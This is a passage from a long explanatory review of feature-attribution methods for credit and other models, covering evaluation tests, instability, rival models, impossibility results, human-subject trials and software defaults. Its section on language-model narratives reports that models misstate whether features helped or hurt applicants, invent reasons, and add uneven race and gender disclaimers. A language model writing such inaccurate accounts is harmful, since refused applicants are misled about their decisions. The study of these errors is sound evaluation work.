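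Insertion tests rank methods more consistently, but this is because their scores depend mostly on unrealistic images. The tests start from an image made entirely of substitute pixels, and in Picard and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was very unlike real ones. A method can score well simply by quickly making the image resemble a real one. *AttributionLab* (2023) confirms the problem using networks designed to have known correct attributions. When a network reacted to inputs unlike its training data, the insertion and deletion rankings differed significantly from the correct ones.

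Even a good score may not show how the network reached its answer. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), heat maps optimised for these tests kept their high scores after the researchers disabled the internal features behind the original prediction. The highlighted pixels could still produce the right output, apparently through other features. Deletion is still a quick way to catch gross errors such as the false debt reason, provided the analyst repeats it with several substitutes and reports all the results.

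### Comparing with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating data from a formula they chose. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 paper by Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino, reports one such experiment. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median correlation of only about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

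They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the true weights for the top ten features. They repeated this 500 times. With independent features, rank agreement was close to a perfect 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest true weights dropped out of the top ten.

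Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable when features are correlated. But they compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with the models the methods explained. Suppose that only income causes default, and the lender uses the explainable boosting machine trained on the loan population, which learned 10 + 25I + 25D + 10M. An explanation that gives income and debt equal weight is exactly right about this model, but it would count as wrong in their comparison.

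The linear regression could help to separate the two kinds of error. For a linear model, SHAP with independent filling gives each feature its coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, however strongly the features are correlated. The slope of a partial dependence plot is also the coefficient. A poor ranking for that model would therefore suggest a problem with the fitted coefficients rather than with these two methods. For forests, both kinds of error are likely, because the methods also query the model in regions where it has no data. The experiment is good evidence that a feature ranking can be a poor guide to what drives an outcome, but much weaker evidence that the explanations misdescribe the models.

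Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, shows how to test for an explainer's errors separately from the model's. Oh's method compares a feature's effect alone with its effect in the full case. For low income under model A, these effects are 20 and 35 points, and the 15-point difference is the interaction. Oh first applied the method to the true functions, where any error must come from the explainer. It recovered the interactions exactly and reported no false ones. Oh then applied it to models trained on data from those functions, where errors can also come from what the models learned wrongly. In this test, 86–91% of the top-ranked pairs for individual predictions were real interactions.

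The right answer can be hard to define even in artificial data. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) divides the true importance equally among correlated features, but acknowledges that a model may use only one of a correlated pair, in which case an explanation that credits only that one is legitimate. In a search for relevant genes, Chen and colleagues found that independent filling recovered more of the true features from a model that spread its weight across correlated genes than from a sparse one, so the result depended on the model as well as the explanation method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best in all conditions, so a method's reputation is not enough reason to adopt it.

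### Repeating the explanation and the training

A lender that doesn't know the correct explanation can at least check whether it gets the same one twice. The borrower whose top three reasons changed completely between two SHAP runs comes from a larger study by Hwang and colleagues. They used five types of model and four datasets, which had between 392 and 45,960 people. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and drew a new sample of 100 background cases each time. In another, they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model. Each set had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person.

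The largest reported changes in the leading feature occurred with a neural network designed for tables, on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. For the same model and borrower, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of pairs. Choosing the background cases more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. With the same type of network on the two smallest datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

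These changes barely affected a common measure of stability, the overall distance between two lists of attributions. Almost no pairs exceeded the study's threshold on that measure, probably because many features had nearly equal attributions and a tiny change was enough to reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even when the model made a prediction with high confidence.

A very small background sample can change the order of the features. Suppose the lender explains model A's refusal using ten people, of whom only two have neither low income nor high debt and eight have no missed payment. Income then gets 5.5 points, debt 4.5 and the missed payment 8, so the missed payment comes first. With the full population, the values are 13.75, 11.25 and 7.5, so it comes last. A sample of 100 would rarely be so unbalanced, but a real model with 50 features has many values that are closer together,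 and a smaller imbalance could reorder them.

Resampling the background data generally caused more disagreement between explanations than retraining the model did on the two larger datasets, but less on the smaller ones. A lender with many borrowers might therefore start by enlarging the background sample, although this takes a lot of computing time. In one configuration, a single run explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Condensing the background into a few cluster averages made the explanations much more consistent between runs, but moved them further from those based on all the training data. On the borrower dataset, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanations by more than the study's threshold in 78–90% of comparisons.

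An explanation can also be repeated with a second method. Methods often conflict, which Krishna and colleagues called the "disagreement problem". A conflict need not mean that either method is wrong. For low income under model A, the gradient is 35 points and the Shapley value is 27.5, and both are correct because they answer different questions. Oh notes that agreement doesn't prove that either method is right. Under model B, for example, Shapley values that condition on known features and a plain comparison of borrowers with and without high debt both show debt contributing to a refusal in which it played no part.

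Even when researchers average results over repeated retraining, models with similar accuracy can rank different features highest. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. There was one model for each combination of 100 strengths of a penalty on large coefficients and 100 divisions of the patients into training and test groups. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but was never in the top 50 for weakly penalised models.

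Researchers commonly try a grid of penalty strengths, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated researchers who each averaged 100 explanations, from ten penalty strengths on ten divisions of the patients, and reported 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports. The typical report shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest single model, but the centre of the grid largely determined which model that was (rank correlation 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers). A similar pattern appeared with a deterministic form of SHAP, so noise in the explainer can't account for it.

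The choice of grid could affect which genes a laboratory studies next. Bensmail compared grids whose centres were a thousandfold apart and set aside the genes that both kinds of model ranked highly. Of the ten genes a researcher would then follow up, only 2.4 on average were the same. The models' average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points.

Averaging can also produce an explanation that fits none of the models. In 43 of the 50 reports, the list combined genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any of the models used to produce it did. If a lender averaged the Shapley values for models A and B against the reference applicant, income would get 38.75 points, debt 11.25 and the missed payment 10. These values are wrong for both models. They would be right if the lender scored applicants with the average of the two models, because Shapley values are additive, but the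 simulated researchers built no such combined model. Bensmail recommends reporting how much of a published list any single fitted model contains. After reconstructing one published workflow and refitting it on 20 resamples of the patients, Bensmail found that the closest model contained only 23 of the 50 reported genes.

### Comparing rival models

Rival models can remain even if every explanation is exact and repeatable. A third model, C, gives everyone in the population the same score as A and B:

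risk = 10 + 40I − 10D + 10M + 20ID

| Result for the refused applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70, refuse | 70, refuse | 70, refuse |
| Shapley values for income, debt, payment | 27.5, 22.5, 10 | 50, 0, 10 | 50, 0, 10 |
| Score without the high debt only | 40, grant | 70, refuse | 60, refuse |
| Score without the low income only | 35, grant | 20, grant | 10, grant |

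Removing only the high debt gives a different result for each of the three models. The Shapley values differ between A and B but are the same for B and C. Debt has a Shapley value of 0 under both B and C, even though removing it lowers the score by 10 points under C.

A rival model can also reverse the ranking of features. The model 10 + 50D + 10M scores the population as well as B does, but it ranks debt first and gives income no weight. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. If two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders, a ranking that matches both must change between them. It can stay the same only if it leaves the two features tied. A proof-checking program verified the argument.

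Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking reversals to below 1% and left interchangeable features tied. A tie is a fair description of what the data can support, but it doesn't explain a refusal by model B, which used only income.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting correlated features as a group. Income and debt together get 50 points under all four models, so the group's share doesn't depend on which model the lender chose. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives this approach some theoretical support. It proves that attributions to single features fail for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. The applicant still can't learn from the group total whether clearing the debt would help.

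### What an attribution cannot reveal

Model C is a small example of a general limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered the use of attributions to infer how a model behaves near one case, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the risk. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the gap being explained. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

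The theorem assumes that the feature varies over an interval around the case, and that some of the background data lie outside the part of that interval the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are usually rich enough.

Suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether a model's risk falls or rises with income. Let specificity be the probability that the rule recognises a falling model, and sensitivity the probability that it recognises a rising one, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. Then

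specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 1/2 on both measures, and always answering "rising" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule based on the attribution can beat such guessing.

A model that uses only income shows why. If the applicant's score is 70 and the average is 37.5, completeness requires income's attribution to be 32.5, whether a small raise would increase or lower the score. With more features, a flexible model can still behave in any chosen way near the applicant, because its scores elsewhere can be set to produce the same attribution.

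The theorem therefore means that, without knowing more about the model, a user can't take a positive attribution as proof that reducing the feature would lower the score, or a zero attribution as proof that the model ignores the feature. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to LIME and plain gradients, because those two methods aren't complete. The yes/no features of the loan example also fall outside its assumptions, although model C shows that the same mistake is possible there. Users can still use Shapley values to divide a difference among features.

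Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the bad cases in their worst-case theorem are rare in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well explanation methods could tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The results don't show that gradients are better for every purpose, because the tabular networks were small and the questions concerned small changes to the input, which suits gradients.

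*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), from Ulrike von Luxburg's group at the University of Tübingen, examines what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. It starts with the set of models the person considers possible. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper defines an explanation as informative if, on a random sample of other cases, it can rule out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before.

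| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP with independent filling | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual: some case with the other decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
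| Counterfactual: the nearest such case | None of the classes above | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A tree of unlimited depth can isolate each case in a tiny leaf, so it can produce any predictions on a finite sample and still give the applicant the same SHAP values. For the same reason, adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. The nearest counterfactual is more useful because every case closer to the applicant must get the same decision, but search software usually can't guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

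Günther and colleagues also consider data in which two features are always equal, as income and debt are in the loan population. With such data, SHAP values can be uninformative even for simple step functions, for the same reason that replacing model A with model B changes the attributions without changing anyone's score.

Their standard is strict because an explanation must rule out possibilities with certainty. Ordinary training may rarely produce the contrived trees in their proofs, and they leave a version based on probability to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding bugs or exploring data. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend also telling the recipient something about the model's complexity. In the loan example, a reader who knew that the model had no interactions could rule out model C and then work out model B's formula exactly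 from the values 50, 0 and 10.

### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then running the model to find out. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by more than ε. The analyst tries n random values in that range and looks for such a change. Any change found is real, so there are no false alarms. If the output can't change faster than L for each unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a change that exists is at least

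1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can move together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features at the same settings. The analyst also has to know L, which is the kind of limit on complexity that Günther and colleagues want recipients to have.

Many questions about a loan take much less computation to answer. "Would I get the loan if I cleared the debt?" takes one extra run, and the answer is yes under model A and no under B and C. A lender could also check the answers to its questions under every rival model it considered. All the rivals here would still refuse the applicant even if the missed payment were removed from the record, so that statement would remain true if the lender switched between them. But a promise based on model A that clearing the debt would secure the loan would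 be false if the lender switched to B or C.

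## What explanations do to human decisions

Suppose a loan officer reviews model A's decisions and can overrule them. Even a perfect explanation of the model may not help, because the officer needs to know whether the applicant will repay, and the explanation only shows how the model reached 70. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

### Four outcomes

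Such experiments measure four outcomes. Understanding is people's ability to predict what the model will do. Confidence is how sure they feel about their own decisions. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

Reliance on a model's advice is the hardest effect to measure. Researchers usually ask people for a decision before and after showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct decision to follow wrong advice. It also points out that when the first decision matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the model.

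Suppose the officer reviews 100 applications. The officer's first decision agrees with the model's on 70 of them, and 65 of those decisions are correct. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right on 20 and the officer on 10.

| Result | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer switches to correct advice (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Officer switches to wrong advice (of 10) | 3 | 7 |
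| Final decisions that match the model's | 85 | 93 |
| Final decisions that are correct | 84 | 84 |

The explanation makes the officer follow the model more often, but the extra mistakes cancel out the extra corrections. Anyone who measured only agreement would think the explanation had worked. Published studies measure both agreement and errors in reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists agreement with the AI among the measures of reliance, along with separate counts of over-reliance and under-reliance.

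### Eight kinds of Shapley value, 3,735 reviews

The most relevant recent evidence for a lender comes from a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, who built their fast estimator of Shapley values for it. In the study, 37 people made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered consumer credit, home equity loans, income, maternal health and card fraud.

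For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the case's data. Most cases also came with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The attributions used one of eight definitions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features. The display looked the same for all eight, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. They judged each case as risky or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

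The results are odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If someone reported strong confidence in half of all cases without explanations, a ratio of 1.5 would mean 60% of cases with them. The table shows accuracy and confidence relative to cases without an explanation, and clarity relative to the average explanation.

| Source of the values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
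|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from the whole range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Population, features drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Population, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Cases that match on the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
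| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No definition reliably improved accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. The 1.30 in the last row is weaker evidence, because testing eight definitions can produce a borderline result by chance.

The fast estimator was least accurate for two of the three definitions that raised participants' confidence. Its top feature agreed with that of a long KernelSHAP run only 63% of the time for matching cases and 53% for altered cases. Participants therefore became more confident after seeing charts that often put the wrong feature first.

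Standard quality scores didn't predict which explanations people found clear. Filling in zeros did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. Using cases with scores in a chosen range did best on the insertion test and concentrated the attributions on the fewest features, but participants also found it confusing. Across individual cases, no standard score was positively associated with clarity or confidence. A lender can still use these scores to check an explanation against the model, but not to choose one that its staff will understand.

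The study has important limits. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and about two-thirds of the 37 already knew Shapley values. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. If people were right in 75% of cases without an explanation, the result for features drawn separately would be compatible with an accuracy of about 71% to 84%, so a useful gain remains possible.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Higher confidence without better accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias. But participants never recorded a decision before seeing the score, so the study couldn't count how often they abandoned a correct decision. It also couldn't show what happens after months of use. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that people who learn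 the correct answer after each case can work out when to trust the AI, and that explanations may help them do so.

### Earlier experiments on formulas and highlighted words

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results from four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants were given a model with two features and others one with eight, and half of each group could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models predicted the same price for all but one.

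People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely, although that would have improved their estimates. The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 per bathroom and priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

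The formula may have given people too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments. A lender's software could likewise ask the officer for a decision before showing the score, and flag any applicant unlike past borrowers, such as someone with a low income but without high debt.

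Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated earlier studies that had found a benefit from explanations, including one on loan defaults. In every one, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together, so explanations could have helped just by making people defer to the AI. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered law school admission questions.

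On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, but those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either, even when human experts wrote them. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. This didn't happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

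The team also tried explaining the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less readily with doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. The explanations gave them a reason to distrust the AI but didn't help them find the right answer.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged teaching tasks with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online group 75.5%.

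### Trials that found a benefit

The most striking positive result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and all four diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. Of the other three, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

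The form of an explanation can matter more than whether one is given. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy, and radiologists who saw it accepted the model's first suggestion in 63–80% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with about 25–31% in the other two AI groups.

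But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave just a diagnosis. If radiologists always followed the advice, this difference could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. An analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally good or bad in all the AI groups. This comparison left out the cases where AI support made the most difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit, but we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the explanation.

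In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) kept the AI's advice more nearly the same with and without explanations. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions, first with an AI's prediction and later with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation listed visual signs that dermatologists use and marked where those signs appeared in the image. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, an average gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

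Because everyone saw the images without explanations first, some of this gain may come from seeing them twice. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, since studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember few medical images. They also report no significant gain in their earlier study, where the AI displayed every sign it had detected, including doubtful ones. In the new study, it displayed only the sign detected with the highest confidence.

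The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another medical study, in which the explanation gave almost no benefit. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The heat map's extra 0.8 points were not statistically significant. A trial that compared only the first and last figures would have found a 6-point gain, which would have made the explanation look very effective.

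Some results outside specialist diagnosis are more positive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found that explanations improved performance when 4,302 members of the public classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found that heat maps helped experts with visual inspection tasks.

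One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check the answer themselves in these tasks. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion has a particular sign can look for it in the marked area. A loan officer who reads that low income added 13.75 points has nothing comparable to look at to tell whether the applicant will repay. But being able to look isn't enough, because the neurosurgeons' heat maps also marked places on the image. The dermatologists' explanations also described what the AI had found there, which may matter too.

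### When a language model writes the explanation

Few applicants can read a chart of Shapley values, so some developers give the values to a language model and ask it to write a short narrative. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often such narratives are wrong. They trained models on data about credit, employment, school results and law school, and took 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models then explained every decision, using the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the narratives correctly stated each feature's value, direction and rank.

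| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank | Direction, credit data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

Direction matters most to an applicant because it shows whether a fact counted for or against them. If errors occurred independently, about 4% of narratives from the best model and 64% from the worst would get at least one of the three directions wrong. Newer models may do better, but even at 4%, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would send about 4,000 of them misleading letters.

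Most of these mistakes sound reasonable. In 86% of the direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a problem. In the loan example, someone with low income, high debt and no missed payments scores 60 under model A. Compared with the whole population, the clean payment record gets −2.5 points, so it helped. A narrative that blamed the refusal on "your payment history" would be false, but the applicant would have no reason to doubt it.

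Language models can also generate unfounded reasons for a prediction when the leading features don't support it. The school model predicted that some students would fail even though all three leading features pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then described strengths as weaknesses, writing to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, the narratives gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding a person's sex from the language model wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the experience figure.

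The two most accurate models showed no such gap, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different one. When it knew an applicant's race, it told 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Narratives had a limit of 250 words, and those with this disclaimer left out more of the applicant's other details.

Software can catch many of these errors. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract each feature's rank and direction from the narrative, then compares them with the SHAP table. When the researchers shuffled the values before generating narratives, the check caught every faulty one. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a similar check to report errors as feedback. The check itself makes some mistakes, as Van den Bulck and colleagues found when they reviewed 100 extractions by hand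 and judged 94 fully correct. A lender could avoid the problem by having software fill in fixed sentences from the table, as in the Feedzai study, though the letters would be stiffer.

A perfect match with the table shows only that the narrative reports the SHAP values correctly. If those values are computed by conditioning on known features, a narrative that attributes a refusal by model B to debt would match the table and still be false.

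Explanations that are easier to follow may also make people trust a model too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains a model in conversation, and found that users' better understanding and greater trust could partly explain why they over-relied on the AI. This risk applies to a loan officer who reads a fluent paragraph beside every score, but not quite to an applicant reading a refusal letter.

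### Developers looking for faults

One odd chart can be enough to make developers investigate a model or its data for faults. Bansal and colleagues cite an additive model of pneumonia risk whose charts showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Medical experts recognised this as a misleading pattern in the data, which they could not have identified from an accuracy figure alone.

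But developers often miss such clues. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model, its data and either SHAP charts or the charts of an additive model. The exercise contained six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 on average. For one problem, the team had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as someone might do when carelessly filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38, which only four participants questioned. Another participant wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense".

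Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those given the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those given SHAP charts. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially with the additive charts, but were no less willing to deploy it. The study had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the tools helped people find more faults.

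A developer can also look for the cause of an error in the wrong place. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training images. It then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM heat map of one of these mistakes couldn't reveal the cause, because the patch wasn't in the image. The researchers found the cause by identifying the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

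Developers can usually check a suspicion much faster than loan officers can. A developer who wonders about the spike at 38 can count the people of that age in the data within minutes. A loan officer who doubts a score may have to wait years to learn whether the applicant repays, and will never find out if the lender refuses the loan.

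## Software and records that support a justification

A developer can check a suspicious chart within minutes, but only while the data, model and settings behind it still exist. By the time an applicant disputes a loan refusal, the lender may have replaced all three, and it can then reproduce its explanation only if it recorded what it used.

### Software for each task

The usual tool for attributions is SHAP, a free Python package (version 0.54.1 dates from October 2026). It has fast explainers for trees, linear models and neural networks, and a slower one, KernelExplainer, that works on any function. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) show why a lender should record which version it used. Version 0.47.1, from March 2025, fixed incorrect values for missing data in some tree models. If a lender refused applicants who had left the income box blank and explained those decisions before the fix, it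 may have given wrong reasons, and without version numbers it can't tell which letters to recheck. In 2024, version 0.45.0 changed the layout of results for models with several outputs. Code that selects the second item used to return everyone's attributions for the second class, but now returns the second person's attributions for every class.

LIME's Python package has hardly changed for years. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists 0.2.0.1 as the latest version, and DepScope's *lime* dates that release to June 2020. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* recorded 124 open issues and no change to the code since July 2024. A separate R version is more active, and R Observatory lists a release in October 2026. Old software can still compute the right answer, but a lender that depends on the Python package may have to repair any faults itself.

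*Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes Captum, a package for neural networks built with PyTorch. Captum, now at version 0.9.0, includes integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and concept vectors. It can also return the difference between the sum of the attributions and the total they should add up to, so an analyst knows when to use more steps. The guide states that a zero attribution means the feature contributed nothing, which is wrong for debt under model C.

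InterpretML trains explainable boosting machines and draws their charts. According to NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), a March 2026 release fixed a fault in which the number −0.0 created an unpredictable category. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026), which covers the R version, describes these models as being as accurate as boosted trees, but the TabArena rankings contradict this.

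DiCE, from Microsoft Research, searches for several different counterfactuals. The analyst can mark features that a person can't change and set limits on the rest. Its default search is random, so a record should include the seed, the number that fixes the random draws. DALEX puts different models in a common wrapper so that an analyst can run the same explanation on each.

Cloud companies sell similar methods as hosted services. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes KernelSHAP values, and Microsoft has combined InterpretML and DiCE in an Azure dashboard. These services save work but make some choices for the customer. For example, if a lender supplies no background data, Clarify creates a baseline by clustering the dataset. Hwang and colleagues found that the baseline can change which features rank highest. The provider may also change the software later, so a lender should save the settings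 and results of each run.

### Defaults that change the answer

The method SHAP's tree explainer uses depends on whether the analyst supplies background data. If so, the explainer fills in absent features independently; otherwise, it uses the counts of training cases stored in the tree. This automatic selection became the default in version 0.47.

Suppose a tree computes model A by splitting on income first and then on debt, and its recorded counts match the loan population. If only low income is known, the expected score rises from 37.5 to 62.5, because every case with low income went down the high-debt branch. If only high debt is known, half the weight still goes to people with sufficient income, and the score rises only to 45. Income therefore gets 21.25 points and debt 3.75. A tree that splits on debt first gives each applicant the same score as the first tree does, but income gets 5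 points and debt 20. Real trees rarely have branches that no training case reached, but often have branches that very few reached, so similar differences can occur.

| Settings for the refused applicant, model A | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population as background data | 13.75 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| No background data, tree splits on income first | 21.25 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
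| No background data, tree splits on debt first | 5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Other refused applicants as background data | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Reference applicant, in points | 27.5 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Reference applicant, in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.12 | 0.57 |

The last row shows another default, which is that the tree explainer attributes the log-odds of a yes/no XGBoost model, not the probability. If model A's scores are percentages, using log-odds changes the units of the attributions and raises the missed payment's share from 17% to 19%. The tutorial *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) explains an XGBoost model of bank customers with a single line of code that sets neither the background data nor the output. Both are therefore left at their defaults, and someone who copied the line might not know that either could be set.

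Another component of SHAP, which fills in absent features for tabular data, keeps only 100 background rows unless the analyst raises the limit, so someone who supplies 45,000 borrowers may get an explanation based on 100 of them. SHAP has logged a message about this only since version 0.52.0, in May 2026. According to ModelOriented, the R package kernelshap draws up to 200 background rows from the cases to be explained if the analyst supplies no background data. This default is riskier because a lender that explained only its refusals would be comparing refused applicants with each other, and would get the misleading result in the fourth row of the table.

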